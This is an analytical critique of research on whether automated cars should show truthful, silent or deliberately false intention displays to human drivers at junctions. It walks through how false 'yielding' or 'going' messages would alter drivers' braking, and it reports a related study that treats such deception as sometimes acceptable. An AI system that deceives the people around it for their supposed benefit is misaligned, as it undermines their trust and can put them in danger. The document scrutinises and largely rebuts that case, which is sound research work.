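The preprint's equations for *c* do not match its description of *c*. The equation for the driver combines the car's clearing time with the car's distance and speed instead of the driver's. In the example, this gives 2(30 − 40) ÷ 16 = −1.25 instead of −0.5, and the result would still be −1.25 if the driver were 200 metres away. The equation for the car has the same fault and gives −0.8 instead of −1.6. Zhou and colleagues, who share an author with the left-turn paper, print a similar measure with the braking vehicle's own distance and speed. Their measure uses the time when the other vehicle reaches the conflict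 point rather than when it clears it, but the logic is the same.

Using the printed equations with the estimated coefficients lowers the chance of "driver yields, car goes" in the example from 65% to 12%. The most likely outcome becomes "driver turns, car yields", at 45%.

The estimates themselves suggest that the error is only in the printing. Subtracting one of the driver's payoffs from the other shows when a driver prefers to turn in front of a car that goes:

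−2.405 + 3.933*a* − 3.475*c* > 0

With *a* at zero, the driver sensibly turns if *c* is below −0.69, meaning that waiting would require braking harder than 0.69 metres per second squared. With the printed equation, however, *c* becomes more negative the sooner a steadily moving car will clear the junction, so the same coefficients would mean that drivers are more willing to turn the closer the car is. The calibration probably used the correct formula, and the published data and code would settle the question.

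### What the traffic cannot reveal about the driver

Even if the code is correct, there is a second problem. The driver is the follower, and a follower only compares outcomes in which the leader, here the car, has made the same move. The data can therefore show whether the driver would rather turn or yield in response to each of the car's moves, but not how much better it is for the driver when the car yields than when it goes, because the driver never chooses between the car's moves.

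Subtracting 4 from both of the driver's payoffs when the car goes would leave the gap between them unchanged, so the model would predict the same probabilities and fit equally well. But in the example, the total payoff for "driver yields, car goes" would fall from 4.42 to 0.42, while the total for "driver turns, car yields" would stay at 1.17. A car that used these totals to decide which vehicle should pass first would choose itself under the original payoffs and the driver under the altered ones.

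Determining the driver's payoffs uniquely would require a further restriction, such as setting one constant in each pair to zero. The published equations include no such restriction, so the reported constants may partly depend on where the estimation search started. The straight-going vehicle's payoffs are less affected because, as the leader, it compares outcomes across its own moves.

Adding the two sides' payoffs also requires a common unit. The logit rule measures each side's payoffs relative to the size of its own error, which is the effect on its choices of whatever the camera didn't record. One unit for the driver therefore equals one unit for the car only if the two errors are equally large. These problems matter little for predicting who goes first, but a great deal when Liu and colleagues use total payoffs to decide which outcome a car should try to bring about.

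### 484 encounters at one junction

Liu and colleagues used aerial video of the junction of Jianhe Road and Xianxia Road in Shanghai, shot between 4:00 and 5:30 on a weekday afternoon. They extracted 484 encounters between a left-turning vehicle and an oncoming one. None of the vehicles carried a display.

The film shows who went first but not what each driver originally intended. When both drivers try to go first, one of them still passes first, just as when they agree from the start. To separate the four combinations of intentions, Liu and colleagues looked at how each vehicle's speed changed during the encounter. A driver who kept accelerating, for example, would count as intending to go.

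The prediction is easier than it sounds because the model predicts intentions from acceleration at the start of the encounter, and those intentions were themselves inferred from changes in speed. A vehicle that is already speeding up will probably keep speeding up for at least a short time. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from this overlap between its input and the inferred intentions, and the overlap would exist even if drivers gave no thought to each other's payoffs.

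The encounters may not be independent either, although the likelihood calculation assumes they are. Zhou and colleagues traced 210 left-turning vehicles and 801 oncoming ones in a recording of the same junction made between 4:00 and 5:40 p.m. If the 484 encounters come from the same recording, many left-turning drivers must appear more than once. A cautious driver who waits for three oncoming cars would count as three separate pieces of evidence that drivers yield. The estimates would then be less certain than if they came from 484 independent encounters, and the table of coefficients gives no standard errors.

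Chinese traffic rules require left-turning vehicles to give way, but Zhou and colleagues found that drivers at this junction behaved as though both sides had roughly equal priority. In comparable recordings from Aachen, Germany, the vehicle going straight had clearly higher priority. Payoffs estimated in Shanghai may therefore not describe drivers in Aachen.

### How good is the fit?

Liu and colleagues fitted three versions of the game, in which both vehicles move at once, the left-turning vehicle moves first, or the straight-going vehicle moves first. They describe the errors of all three as low. The last version did best, predicting 83.3% of outcomes correctly with a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.409.

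These two figures are equivalent, and both correspond to 403 correct predictions and 81 wrong ones. If a correct prediction counts as an error of 0 and a wrong one as an error of 1, the mean squared error is the share of wrong predictions. That share is 16.7%, and its square root is 0.409.

The 83.3% figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. If 70% of the encounters fell into one category, a rule that always predicted that category would be right 70% of the time. The paper describes no encounters held back for testing, so the figure is better read as a measure of how closely the model fits the traffic it was built from. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier at the same junction that was right about 96% of the time for left-turning vehicles and 97% for straight-going ones. Its task was easier because it only had to predict who would go first and it used observations from throughout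 each encounter, including late ones, when the answer was often becoming obvious.

The comparison between the three versions isn't quite even. A leader-follower game has exactly one solution unless payoffs tie. A game with simultaneous moves can have two, in which case Liu and colleagues assign them probabilities based on how often each occurs in the data. It can also have no solution unless the players randomise, for example if the driver wants to do the same as the car while the car wants to do the opposite of the driver. Their formula assigns no outcome to such cases, so its four probabilities add up to less than 1. They also treat it as evidence for the version with the straight-going vehicle as leader that its correct predictions had probabilities closer to 1, but a game with a single solution tends to produce that result however drivers behave.

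Comparing the two possible leaders is fairer, because both of those versions always have one solution. Liu and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since the straight-going vehicle usually has right of way. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence of equal priority at the same junction. Another possibility is that oncoming vehicles were usually faster, so left-turning drivers had to react to them regardless of the priority rule.

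### From who moves first to when to disclose

Liu and colleagues conclude from the success of this version that an automated car should disclose its intention in advance. The fit does not support that conclusion, because it shows only which order of moves best describes how people already drive at this junction. To support advice about timing, they would need to compare the outcomes of different orders using the same payoffs.

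In the example, the car goes and the driver yields whether the car leads, the driver leads, or both move at once. If the driver leads, turning gives the driver 0.318, because the car narrowly prefers to go as well, and yielding gives 0.985, so the driver yields. If both move at once, the same outcome is the only solution. The car therefore gains nothing by leading, or by speaking early. In the game with invented payoffs, by contrast, the order decided who got 3 and who got 1. Timing can matter, but the quality of the model's fit doesn't show how often it does. The model could have been used to count those cases across the 484 encounters.

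The result could even count against the display. If left-turning drivers already respond to the straight-going vehicle's movement as though it had moved first, that vehicle is the leader without announcing anything. A display would then help only if it made the movement clearer or made it clear sooner.

Zhou and colleagues tracked how drivers' intentions changed during encounters in Shanghai and Germany. While both vehicles were still far from the conflict point, the two drivers often had incompatible expectations about who would go first. Once either vehicle was less than 2 seconds away, their expectations agreed in more than 95% of cases on average. By then, a message would rarely be needed to resolve a disagreement. This timing is a better reason to disclose early than the order of moves in the fitted game, but both come from drivers who had no display to look at.

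Every response to a message in the model is therefore an assumption. The film shows how drivers reacted to a vehicle that slowed down or kept going, and the model assumes they would react to the word "yielding" as they did to braking. Drivers might respond less to a display because it is easier to fake than braking, or sooner because it is easier to notice. Liu and colleagues later tested a display on people in a driving simulator, but they varied whether its messages were true, not when they appeared.

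## What does the fitted model recommend: disclose, stay silent or mislead?

Liu and colleagues treat the vehicle going straight in the 484 filmed encounters as an automated car with a display. They then use the estimated payoffs for every combination of moves to calculate what it should show. They conclude that the car should disclose its intention truthfully before the driver acts. They base the advice to disclose on the calculated effect of a truthful display, and the advice on timing on the version of the game that best fitted the film. They advise against lying because of concerns about ethics and public trust, even though their calculations suggest that some lies would make turns safer.

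### What a truthful display changes

For each encounter, Liu and colleagues compare the combination of moves that the model predicts without a display with the combination that has the highest total payoff. In 47 encounters (9.7%), the two differ and, on their account, a truthful display can move the encounter from the first to the second. In those 47, the average total payoff rises from 2.67 to 4.39, with the driver's share rising from 1.13 to 2.63 and the car's from 1.54 to 1.75. The display makes no difference in the other 437 encounters, so the average gain over all 484 is about 0.17.

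These averages conceal large transfers between the two sides. The table shows the average changes, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| | Encounters | Driver's payoff | Car's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver gains, car loses** | 21 | +4.32 | −2.29 | +2.03 |
| **Car gains, driver loses** | 22 | −1.23 | +2.43 | +1.20 |
| **Both gain** | 4 | +1.81 | +1.20 | +3.01 |
| **All** | 47 | +1.51 | +0.22 | +1.72 |

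Each unit of payoff that one side gives up brings the other nearly two. Liu and colleagues say that the display therefore turns a non-cooperative game into a cooperative one. But the cooperation depends on how the manufacturer programs the car. A car programmed to maximise only its own payoff would not disclose in the 21 encounters where disclosing lowers that payoff. It would keep to its original move, and the driver would not gain the 4.32. A manufacturer whose customers want short journeys has some reason to program the car this way.

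Silence never does better than the truth in this model, because showing a message takes no effort and the driver always understands it. The model therefore cannot be used to determine when a car should leave its display off to avoid distracting people, which was the purpose of the selective display for pedestrians.

The 26 encounters in which the car gains are harder to explain, and the paper does not address this. As leader, the car can only go or yield, and the driver then makes their best reply. Without a display, the car already picks whichever option gives it the higher payoff. A truthful display adds no third option, so switching to the other one cannot raise the car's payoff.

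Suppose an encounter would end with the driver turning and the car yielding, but both the car's payoff and the total payoff would be higher if the car went and the driver waited. If the driver were willing to wait for a car that goes, the car would have gone without any display. So the driver must prefer to turn even when the car goes, and a truthful "going" gives them no reason to wait.

The calculation may assume that drivers go along with whatever the car is aiming for. Or it may start from the most probable outcome under the logit rule, which can differ from the leader-follower solution when a driver is nearly indifferent. Unless one of these explanations holds and can be justified, a truthful display could account for the improvement in at most 21 encounters (4.3% of the total), and the car loses in all of them.

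### The driver's part of the total

The count of 47 also depends on the driver's payoffs, which the film does not fully determine. Liu and colleagues do not discuss how this affects their totals. The derivation below uses only their equations and estimates, but it is not theirs.

Because the driver moves second, the probabilities of the four outcomes depend on the driver's payoffs through just two differences. Each is the payoff from turning minus the payoff from waiting, once for a car that goes and once for a car that yields:

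*D*(go) = −2.405 + 3.933*a* − 3.475*c*

*D*(yield) = 1.195 + 4.182*a*

Here *a* is the driver's acceleration at the start, and *c* is the highest acceleration that would still let the car clear the junction first. The film can therefore determine five numbers about the driver, but the paper reports ten.

To decide which vehicle should pass first, the car needs to know how much better it is for the driver to go first than to wait while the car goes first. According to the published estimates, this is

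*G* = (2.440 + 2.950*a*) − (3.359 + 1.174*a* + 4.748*c*) = −0.919 + 1.776*a* − 4.748*c*

Adding any number *k* to both of the driver's payoffs when the car goes does not change the probability of any encounter, because *k* cancels out in *D*(go) and *D*(yield) does not contain those payoffs. The model therefore fits the film exactly as well as before, but *G* becomes *G* − *k*. Since *k* can be any number, the film is consistent with any value of *G*.

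The car's own payoffs do not cause this problem. Adding a constant to them leaves the predictions unchanged only if it is added to all four, and that raises every total equally, so no decision changes.

The effect on the results could be large. Suppose the car gives way in the 21 encounters where the driver gains and takes priority in the 22 where the driver loses. Raising the driver's two payoffs by 2.03 would cancel the average gain in the 21, and lowering them by 1.20 would cancel the average gain in the 22. Either change could also make some of the other 437 encounters look like failures for a display to correct. If *k* is large enough, the outcome with the highest total is always one where the car goes, and if *k* is negative and large enough, it is always one where the car yields.

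Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, proves that data cannot determine a quantity if it takes different values under versions of a model that are equivalent in every respect the model specifies. Predicted choice probabilities are the same under all such versions, but levels of satisfaction generally are not. Percentage changes in satisfaction can be especially misleading because they depend on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 2.67 to 4.39 is an improvement of 64%, for example, but the percentage would change if the zero were moved. Gao compares this to temperature, where warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin.

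*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates any finite game into components, one of which is called "nonstrategic". A player's nonstrategic payoff depends only on what the others do, as *k* depends only on whether the car goes. It doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it helps determine how good those equilibria are. By changing this component alone, a modeller can make the equilibria the same as the outcomes in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. So watching people play an equilibrium doesn't show whether they would be better off with a different outcome.

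Longer observation would not necessarily help. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) finds a similar limit when players meet repeatedly. Even when a player's behaviour reveals their payoffs up to an added constant, which is enough to predict how they would respond to a given opponent, it does not reveal their overall welfare.

Liu and colleagues could have avoided the problem by reporting quantities that a camera can record, such as how many seconds of delay a truthful display would save or how often it would stop both vehicles from pressing ahead. They could also have put the missing choice to drivers directly, for instance by asking how many seconds they would give up elsewhere on the journey to pass first.

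### How a lie could make a turn safer

For false displays, Liu and colleagues use a measure that a camera can record, post-encroachment time (PET). PET is the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it, and a longer PET is safer. The false display is meant to lengthen PET without changing which vehicle goes first.

Suppose the car plans to go and wants the driver to wait, but displays "yielding". The driver expects the car to slow down and clear the junction later than it will. If the driver still prefers to wait, they brake harder, aiming to arrive behind a slow car. The car then passes at its normal speed, so the driver reaches the conflict point well after the car has cleared it.

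The opposite lie, in which the car plans to yield but displays "going", works by hurrying the driver. A driver who still prefers to turn speeds up to get clear, while the car slows down as planned.

In both cases, the driver makes the same choice they would have made if told the truth, and only the braking or acceleration changes. Liu and colleagues find 40 encounters (8.3%) in which such a lie would succeed. They then simulate one typical case of each lie and search a range of starting speeds and accelerations for others.

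| | Car passes first | Driver passes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Car's plan and display** | Goes, shows "yielding" | Yields, shows "going" |
| **Filmed encounters where the lie succeeds** | 28 | 12 |
| **Average PET in dangerous encounters** | 2.12 s, rising to 2.23 s | 1.68 s, rising to 1.98 s |
| **PET in the simulated case** | 2.7 s, rising to 3.4 s | 2.8 s, rising to 3.9 s |
| **Share of simulated starting states** | 8.48% | 5.57% |

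"Dangerous" here means a PET below 3 seconds, and both averages are still below that after the lie. The gains are 0.11 and 0.30 seconds, in which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers about 1 and 3 metres. These gains are calculated rather than observed, because no vehicle in the film had a display and nobody in it was deceived. The larger gain is based on at most 12 encounters.

The figures for truthful displays measure total payoff and those for false displays measure PET, so they cannot show whether lying is better than telling the truth. The two measures can also conflict. The payoffs use acceleration to stand for risk, so harder braking implies a worse encounter for the driver, but the more common lie lengthens PET by making the driver brake harder. The model counts the longer gap as a benefit without subtracting the driver's discomfort or the danger to a vehicle following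 close behind.

These lies also show a gap in the behavioural definition of deception used for software agents, which requires that the person would have acted differently had they known the truth. Under it, if turning and waiting are the only possible actions, a driver who would have waited anyway has not been deceived. The lie counts as deception only if the modeller treats how hard the driver brakes as part of the action.

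### What the simulations assume

Liu and colleagues first calculated the effect on PET with simple equations of motion. They acknowledge that the resulting paths might not match real driving, so they then simulated the two typical cases in more detail. They fitted smooth curves to the filmed paths, and a control program steered each vehicle along its curve, updating ten times a second. Both vehicles kept their initial acceleration up to the stop line. Once one had passed the conflict point, both accelerated through the junction at 2 metres per second squared.

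Between those two moments, the program gave the driver a fixed acceleration. When the car was to pass first, an undeceived driver braked at 1.5 metres per second squared and a deceived one at 2.5. When the driver was to pass first, an undeceived driver slowed at 0.5 and a deceived one held a steady speed.

The simulation therefore shows that a driver who brakes harder arrives later and that one who does not slow down arrives sooner. It provides no evidence that a false message would make anyone drive that way, because the deceived driver's response was an input. If the program had given both drivers the same acceleration, the false message would have had no effect.

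Liu and colleagues varied the starting speed and acceleration of both vehicles within the range seen in the film, while keeping their positions fixed. A lie succeeded in 14.05% of these combinations. They call this slightly higher than the 8.3% in the filmed encounters, though it is about 1.7 times as high. If the search gave every combination equal weight, unusual ones would count as much as common ones, and the 14.05% would not predict how often a lie could succeed in real traffic. The 8.3% is a better guide to that, provided the model describes drivers accurately.

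### When the driver turns after all

Liu and colleagues say that a car must avoid failed deception. A failed "yielding" lie is more dangerous than a failed "going" lie, because the driver turns in front of a car that never intended to stop. When a "going" lie fails, both vehicles hold back and lose some time.

The published estimates give a rough idea of how often the dangerous failure might occur. The inputs here are illustrative and do not describe a filmed encounter. The driver is 20 metres from the conflict zone, travelling at 6.25 metres per second and already braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. The car has zero acceleration, intends to go and will clear the zone in 4 seconds. To let it pass, the driver needs an acceleration of

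*c* = 2(20 − 6.25 × 4) ÷ 4² = −0.625

If the display truthfully shows "going", waiting is worth −0.196 to the driver and turning is worth −2.395. The difference is 2.20, so under the logit rule the driver has a 90% chance of waiting. If the display shows "yielding", waiting is worth 1.861 and turning is worth 0.965. The difference is only 0.896, so the chance of waiting falls to 71%.

Waiting has the higher payoff under either message, so the lie succeeds on those payoffs alone. But lying raises from 10% to 29% the chance that the driver turns into the car's path. If all 28 filmed encounters were like this one, lying every time would produce about 8 conflicts, compared with about 3 for honesty. The driver or the car might still brake in time, but a successful lie adds a tenth of a second of PET, which is a small benefit for the added risk.

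How much risk the lie adds depends on how hard the driver would have to brake to let the car through. With the driver's initial acceleration still at −0.5, the estimates give:

| Braking needed to let the car pass | Chance of turning if told "going" | Chance of turning if told "yielding" |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | 29% |
| **0.625 m/s²** | 10% | 29% |
| **1 m/s²** | 29% | 29% |
| **1.25 m/s²** | 49% | 29% |

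The lie is most harmful when the driver could easily have waited. The estimates imply that the lie makes a turn less likely once waiting requires braking harder than 1 metre per second squared.

That last result is a reason to distrust the estimates as a guide to displays. For a driver with no initial acceleration who would need to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared to let the car through, the model predicts a 94% probability of turning if the driver is told that the car is going and 77% if told that it is yielding. It would be strange for the word "going" to encourage people to turn in front of a car. The estimates more likely reflect what happened in the film, where drivers who were already close and moving fast tended to carry on. The model uses these responses to movement to predict responses to words.

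The published estimates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of when the more common lie works. A driver prefers to wait for a yielding car only if *D*(yield) is negative, which requires the driver to be slowing at more than about 0.29 metres per second squared. Yet Liu and colleagues describe the drivers in these 28 encounters as having lower speed and higher acceleration, and in the simulated starting states that suited this lie, both vehicles tended to be speeding up. Under the published estimates, a driver who is speeding up at 0.5 metres per second squared and sees "yielding" turns with probability 96%, so the lie would cause the conflict it was supposed to make less dangerous.

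Liu and colleagues also find the pattern of accelerations counterintuitive, and attribute it to the way false beliefs change the driver's acceleration. Their calculation may also apply the false belief differently from how they describe it. For example, it might recalculate *c* for a slower car but still use the driver's payoffs for a car that goes. The deceived driver would then be reacting to a slow car that does not plan to give way, rather than to a yielding one.

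### The same gap without a lie

In all these calculations, Liu and colleagues hold the car's driving constant and let only the driver's behaviour change. This makes the effect of the lie easy to isolate, but it leaves out the most obvious alternative to lying, which is for the car to drive differently.

When the driver is to pass first, the car will yield anyway, so it can lengthen PET by slowing a little more. A car 30 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 10 metres per second would arrive in 3 seconds at a steady speed. Braking at about 0.55 metres per second squared would delay it by 0.3 seconds, which matches the average gain from the lie in the filmed encounters. The display could truthfully show "yielding" throughout, and nobody would have to hurry.

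When the car is to pass first, it has less scope to adjust. It could speed up slightly, but few regulators would welcome a car that accelerates into a conflict. It could also show a more informative true message. The model's display has only two messages, "going" and "yielding". The lie works by making the driver expect the car to clear the junction later than it will. Showing "going" with a request to leave more room might have some of the same effect honestly. The case for lying would be stronger if Liu and colleagues had compared it with these options as well as with a plain truthful display.

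### Why Liu and colleagues still recommend the truth

Liu and colleagues say that, from a modelling perspective, benevolent deception is feasible and necessary. They still advise against it, for reasons outside the model, which they give in a discussion that starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

One position they describe holds that deception is wrong whatever it achieves, because it conflicts with the transparency and honesty on which public trust in technology depends. Deception may also gradually lower standards, as people use immediate benefits to justify worse and worse conduct. The second half of this argument is a prediction about consequences, which the left-turn model cannot test because its drivers never lose trust in the display.

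The other position is that a lie should be judged by its results. On this view, deceiving the driver can be the responsible choice if a false message benefits everyone and honesty would increase the danger. The argument holds only if the benefits are real and the lie harms nobody. The 40 encounters give it limited support, because the calculated gains are fractions of a second, the driver has to brake or hurry unnecessarily, and the figures leave out lies that fail.

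Liu and colleagues favour honesty for practical reasons. They argue that automated driving currently depends on public trust, so developers should avoid controversial measures until there is a full ethical framework for the technology. They also call deception ethically unacceptable, and say they studied it to understand how it works and to improve transparent communication, not so that anyone would use it.

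If the public came to trust automated cars, the practical argument would weaken but the ethical objection would remain. The difference matters because Peng and Liu, whose study of lane changes shares an author with the left-turn paper, are more favourable to lying. In their model, drivers can lose trust as they interact with the car. Benevolent deception made the interaction more efficient in up to 59.4% of scenarios and safer in up to 52.7%, but in the most pronounced cases trust collapsed in up to 36.9% of drivers. These are all upper limits, so subtracting one from another would not give a net benefit. Peng and Liu call the loss of trust a major ethical loophole, but still think a well-aligned car could deceive people under some conditions.

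A car following that advice would need an estimate of how much harm each lie does in later encounters, including the same driver's encounters with other manufacturers' cars.

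## How do people respond when the signal may be false?

To estimate how much a lie harms later encounters, researchers have to study people who have reason to doubt the display. Drivers in the fitted left-turn model have no such doubts because the model assumes they believe every message. After their calculations, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment in a virtual-reality driving simulator and warned half of the drivers that the display might show false messages.

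### Twelve drivers warned and twelve not

The 24 participants were aged 21 to 27 and had held a licence for three to nine years. Each turned left across the path of a computer-controlled car that was going straight. A red arrow on the car signalled an intention to go first, and a green arrow signalled an intention to yield. After ten minutes of practice, the participants drove in three conditions: with no display, with a display that was always truthful, and with a display that followed the signalling game and could therefore be deceptive.

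The experimenters told twelve of the drivers beforehand that the display might show false information, and did not warn the other twelve. After each condition, the drivers rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10.

| | No display | Truthful display | Display set by the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwarned drivers:** average PET | 2.80 s | 3.27 s | 3.40 s |
| **Unwarned drivers:** average trust | – | 8.25 | 8.08 |
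| **Warned drivers:** average trust | – | 5.17 | 4.58 |

Liu and colleagues report that PET rose by 18.5% and 23.3% for unwarned drivers, but the averages in their table give increases of 16.8% and 21.4%. A single misprint could explain the mismatch, because both published percentages would be right if the average PET without a display were 2.76 seconds.

The truthful display accounts for 0.47 of the 0.60 seconds gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on lying. The game's display adds the other 0.13 seconds, and lies may explain little of that. According to the model, a lie would succeed in 40 of 484 filmed encounters, or about one in twelve. If the same rate applied in the simulator and each driver met the car once per condition, about one of the twelve unwarned drivers would have seen a false message. If that lie lengthened the driver's PET by 0.30 seconds, the larger of the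 two average gains calculated from the film, it would raise the average for all twelve by 0.025 seconds.

Liu and colleagues do not report how many false messages the display showed. Ye and colleagues, who describe the same experiment as a demonstration of the simulator, list display logs among the recorded data, so it should be possible to count the false messages. Neither account mentions varying the order of the three conditions. If everyone drove without the display first, practice could explain part of the improvement seen with it.

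### The six drivers who improved

Liu and colleagues highlight six of the twelve unwarned drivers. The average PET for these six rose from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 seconds with the game's display. They take this as a sign that the game's display can make dangerous encounters much safer.

The average PET for all twelve drivers rose from 3.27 to 3.40 seconds, so the average for the other six must have fallen from about 3.62 to 3.21. Half of the drivers therefore gained 0.67 seconds on average, while the other half lost 0.41.

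Picking out the drivers who improved is called selecting on the outcome, and it produces an apparent benefit even when there is none. If twelve drivers saw the same truthful display twice, and chance alone changed each driver's PET by about half a second between drives, about six would do better the second time. Those six would show an average gain of about half a second.

Picking the drivers with a PET below 3 seconds under the truthful display would cause a similar problem, because a driver who happened to leave an unusually short gap once will probably leave a longer one next time, whatever the car shows.

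The published averages also limit how strong the evidence for the game's display can be. The average changes for the two halves are 0.54 seconds above and below the overall average change of 0.13 seconds. With only twelve drivers, a spread that wide means the standard error of the overall change is at least 0.16 seconds. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error, so the result here would be at most 0.8, and it would need to be about 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a display that may give false signals is safer than one that never does.

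### What the warning changed

The warning lowered trust by about three points, whether or not the display could give false signals. Liu and colleagues call this and several other differences significant, but they report no significance tests, p-values or confidence intervals. The standard deviations they report for trust range from 1.2 to 2.0 points, so with twelve drivers in each group, a three-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The meaning of the ratings is less clear, because drivers who have just heard that a display might give false signals may rate it low simply because of what they were told.

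The unwarned drivers trusted the game's display almost as much as the truthful one, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to notice deception. But if only one driver in twelve saw a false message, most of the drivers were never exposed to any deception they could have noticed.

With either kind of display, the two vehicles also took longer to clear the conflict point when the driver had been warned. They took longer than with no display, so a display that people distrusted was worse for traffic flow than none.

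Warned drivers had a longer PET than unwarned drivers with the truthful display, and a similar PET with the game's display. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who had designed their disclosure rules for trusting drivers and expected distrust to make the turns more dangerous. The warned drivers may have waited more often, which would lengthen both the gap and the crossing time, but the paper doesn't report which vehicle went first in each group.

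### Giving a message only part of its weight

A driver who half trusts a display might move only half as far from the prior probability as Bayes' rule requires. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, build this idea into the persuasion model, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule that the receiver knows. Their formula is

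belief = (1 − θ) × prior + θ × belief under full trust

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. A driver with θ = 0 ignores the message, and one with θ = 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly.

In the scenario, an automated car and a human driver reach a junction at about the same time. The car has a 20% chance of going and an 80% chance of stopping. The driver can drive on regardless, for a payoff of 1 if the car stops and −3 if it goes. Alternatively, the driver can drive on only if the way is clear, for a payoff of −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes. The second option is better if the driver thinks the car is more than 40% likely to go.

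The car has no display and signals by nudging forward. Every car that will go nudges, and the rule also makes some of the stopping cars nudge so that more drivers take care. If θ, the weight drivers give the nudge, is 0.6, up to about 22% of the stopping cars can nudge and drivers will still take care. Of every 100 cars, 37.5 then nudge on average, and 20 of those, or 53%, will go. Drivers know that 20% of all cars go, so after a nudge they put the chance that the car will go at 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 53% = 40%, which is just enough to make them take care. If drivers trusted the nudge fully, up to 37.5% of the stopping cars could nudge.

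If trust is too low, no signal works. Even if the only cars to nudge were those that will go, the driver's belief would rise to just 0.2 + 0.8θ, which is below 40% for any trust level θ under 0.25. Peng and colleagues recommend that a car facing such a driver default to a safe action, such as always yielding.

They simulated an hour of traffic with eight automated and eight human-driven vehicles on a figure-of-eight track. They set θ at 0.6 for every driver and compared three kinds of automated car:

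| | Collisions per crossing | Drivers who took care |
|---|---|---|
| **Never signals and always yields** | 0 | 0 |
| **Signals as if θ were 1** | 20.3% | 0 |
| **Signals with θ correctly set at 0.6** | 0 | 38.0% |

The cars that overestimated trust nudged too little to persuade anyone. They then went ahead as if they had succeeded, and collided with drivers who had not given way. The collision rate is close to 20% because 20% of the cars intended to go.

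No people took part, and Peng and colleagues say the model still needs testing on human drivers. The simulated drivers followed the formula exactly and the correctly set cars were given the drivers' trust level, so the simulation mainly confirms the calculation. Trust also stayed fixed throughout the hour, and Peng and colleagues leave modelling changes in trust to future work. A real driver who kept seeing cars nudge forward and then stop might trust the nudge less, and the rule would then stop working.

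### Less trust forces a more honest rule

The formula can be applied to the earlier fleet of 1,000 cars, of which 50 are committed and cannot stop. Drivers wait if they think that at least 2/13 of the cars showing "I am going" are committed. At full trust, the fleet's best rule has 275 of the 950 flexible cars bluff. If θ is 0.5, the driver's belief after seeing the message is halfway between 5% and the true share of committed cars among those showing it. The true share must therefore be at least

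2 × 2/13 − 0.05 = 25.8%

and since 50 ÷ 0.258 is about 194, only 144 flexible cars can bluff.

| θ | Flexible cars that bluff | Fleet's average payoff | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 29% | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| **0.75** | 23% | 1.53 | 2.47 |
| **0.5** | 15% | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| **0.25** | 6% | 1.21 | 2.79 |
| **0.11** | 0 | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| **Below 0.109** | No rule works | 0.45 | 2.35 |

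Drivers gain as their trust falls, because the fleet has to signal more honestly to persuade them. But if θ drops below about 0.109, drivers turn in front of every car, including the 50 that cannot stop.

The gain also depends on the fleet detecting the distrust. If it kept its full-trust rule while θ fell to 0.5, drivers would see a 10% chance that a car showing "I am going" was committed. They would turn, and all 50 committed cars would crash, much as the overconfident cars did in the simulation.

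Drivers differ in how much they trust a display, but a fleet may have to use the same rule for all of them. Suppose some drivers trust the display fully (θ = 1) and the rest have θ = 0.5. The more honest rule persuades everyone and gives the fleet a payoff of 1.39. The bolder rule gives it 1.65 from trusting drivers but only 0.45 from the sceptics, so it is better for the fleet only if more than about 78% of drivers trust fully. The sceptics then turn in front of the committed cars. If fewer drivers trust fully, the fleet does better with the more honest rule, so the presence of sceptics protects the trusting drivers from some of the bluffs.

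If the crash penalty rises to 100 for each side, drivers wait for every car in this fleet even without a message, so "I am going" doesn't change what they do. The useful message is now "I can stop". Under an honest rule it is always true, but a driver who only partly trusts it still puts the chance that the car is committed at (1 − θ) × 5%. Turning is the better choice only if this chance is below 2/103, which requires θ to be above about 0.61. Drivers with less trust wait for all 1,000 cars and get 1 on average, when they could have averaged 2.90 by acting on an honest display.

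That outcome resembles the behaviour of the warned drivers in the simulator, who left longer gaps with the truthful display and took longer to get through. The resemblance is loose because a trust rating of 5 out of 10 does not measure θ. Still, it suggests that the possibility of lies can do harm even when every message is true, because drivers no longer act on offers to give way.

### Pedestrians who met a false signal

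The warned drivers had only heard that a display might be wrong. In other experiments, mostly with pedestrians, the display actually failed. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* cites a 2019 experiment by Holländer and co-authors in which a car showed a "halt" symbol and then stopped, or showed a green walking symbol and drove on. Trust fell sharply after the wrong message but recovered as soon as the display worked again.

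The same paper describes a larger test at the University of Leeds, published online in 2020. Sixty people each crossed a virtual road 50 times in front of an automated car. The researchers told them on the consent form that a pulsing band of light on the car meant it was yielding. This was true the first 18 times they saw the light. The 19th time, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car carried on at about 48 km/h. The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not yielding. Of the rest, 35% were on the road when the car passed, and some had walked far enough to be hit.

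Average stated trust fell to around 2 out of 10 after this failure. When the light was accurate again, trust recovered immediately, though not always completely. People still stepped into the road later than they had before.

After six more truthful signals, the light gave another false one. For half of the participants, the working light had always come on one second before the car braked, and nobody in that group was on the road when the car passed. For the others, it had come on one second after braking began, and some of them were again on the road when the car passed. The researchers suggest that the first group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. The other group had seen the light so late in each encounter that they had little time to develop this habit.

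Each person saw 26 lights, two of which (7.7%) were false. That is close to the 8.3% of filmed left turns in which Liu and colleagues found that a lie would succeed. Trust might fall less after the left-turn lies, because they were meant to make people safer, whereas the lies in Leeds put people in danger. But the pedestrians were told clearly what the light meant, and about a third of them followed it without first checking the car's speed. If drivers rely on a display in the same way, a badly judged lie could also be dangerous.

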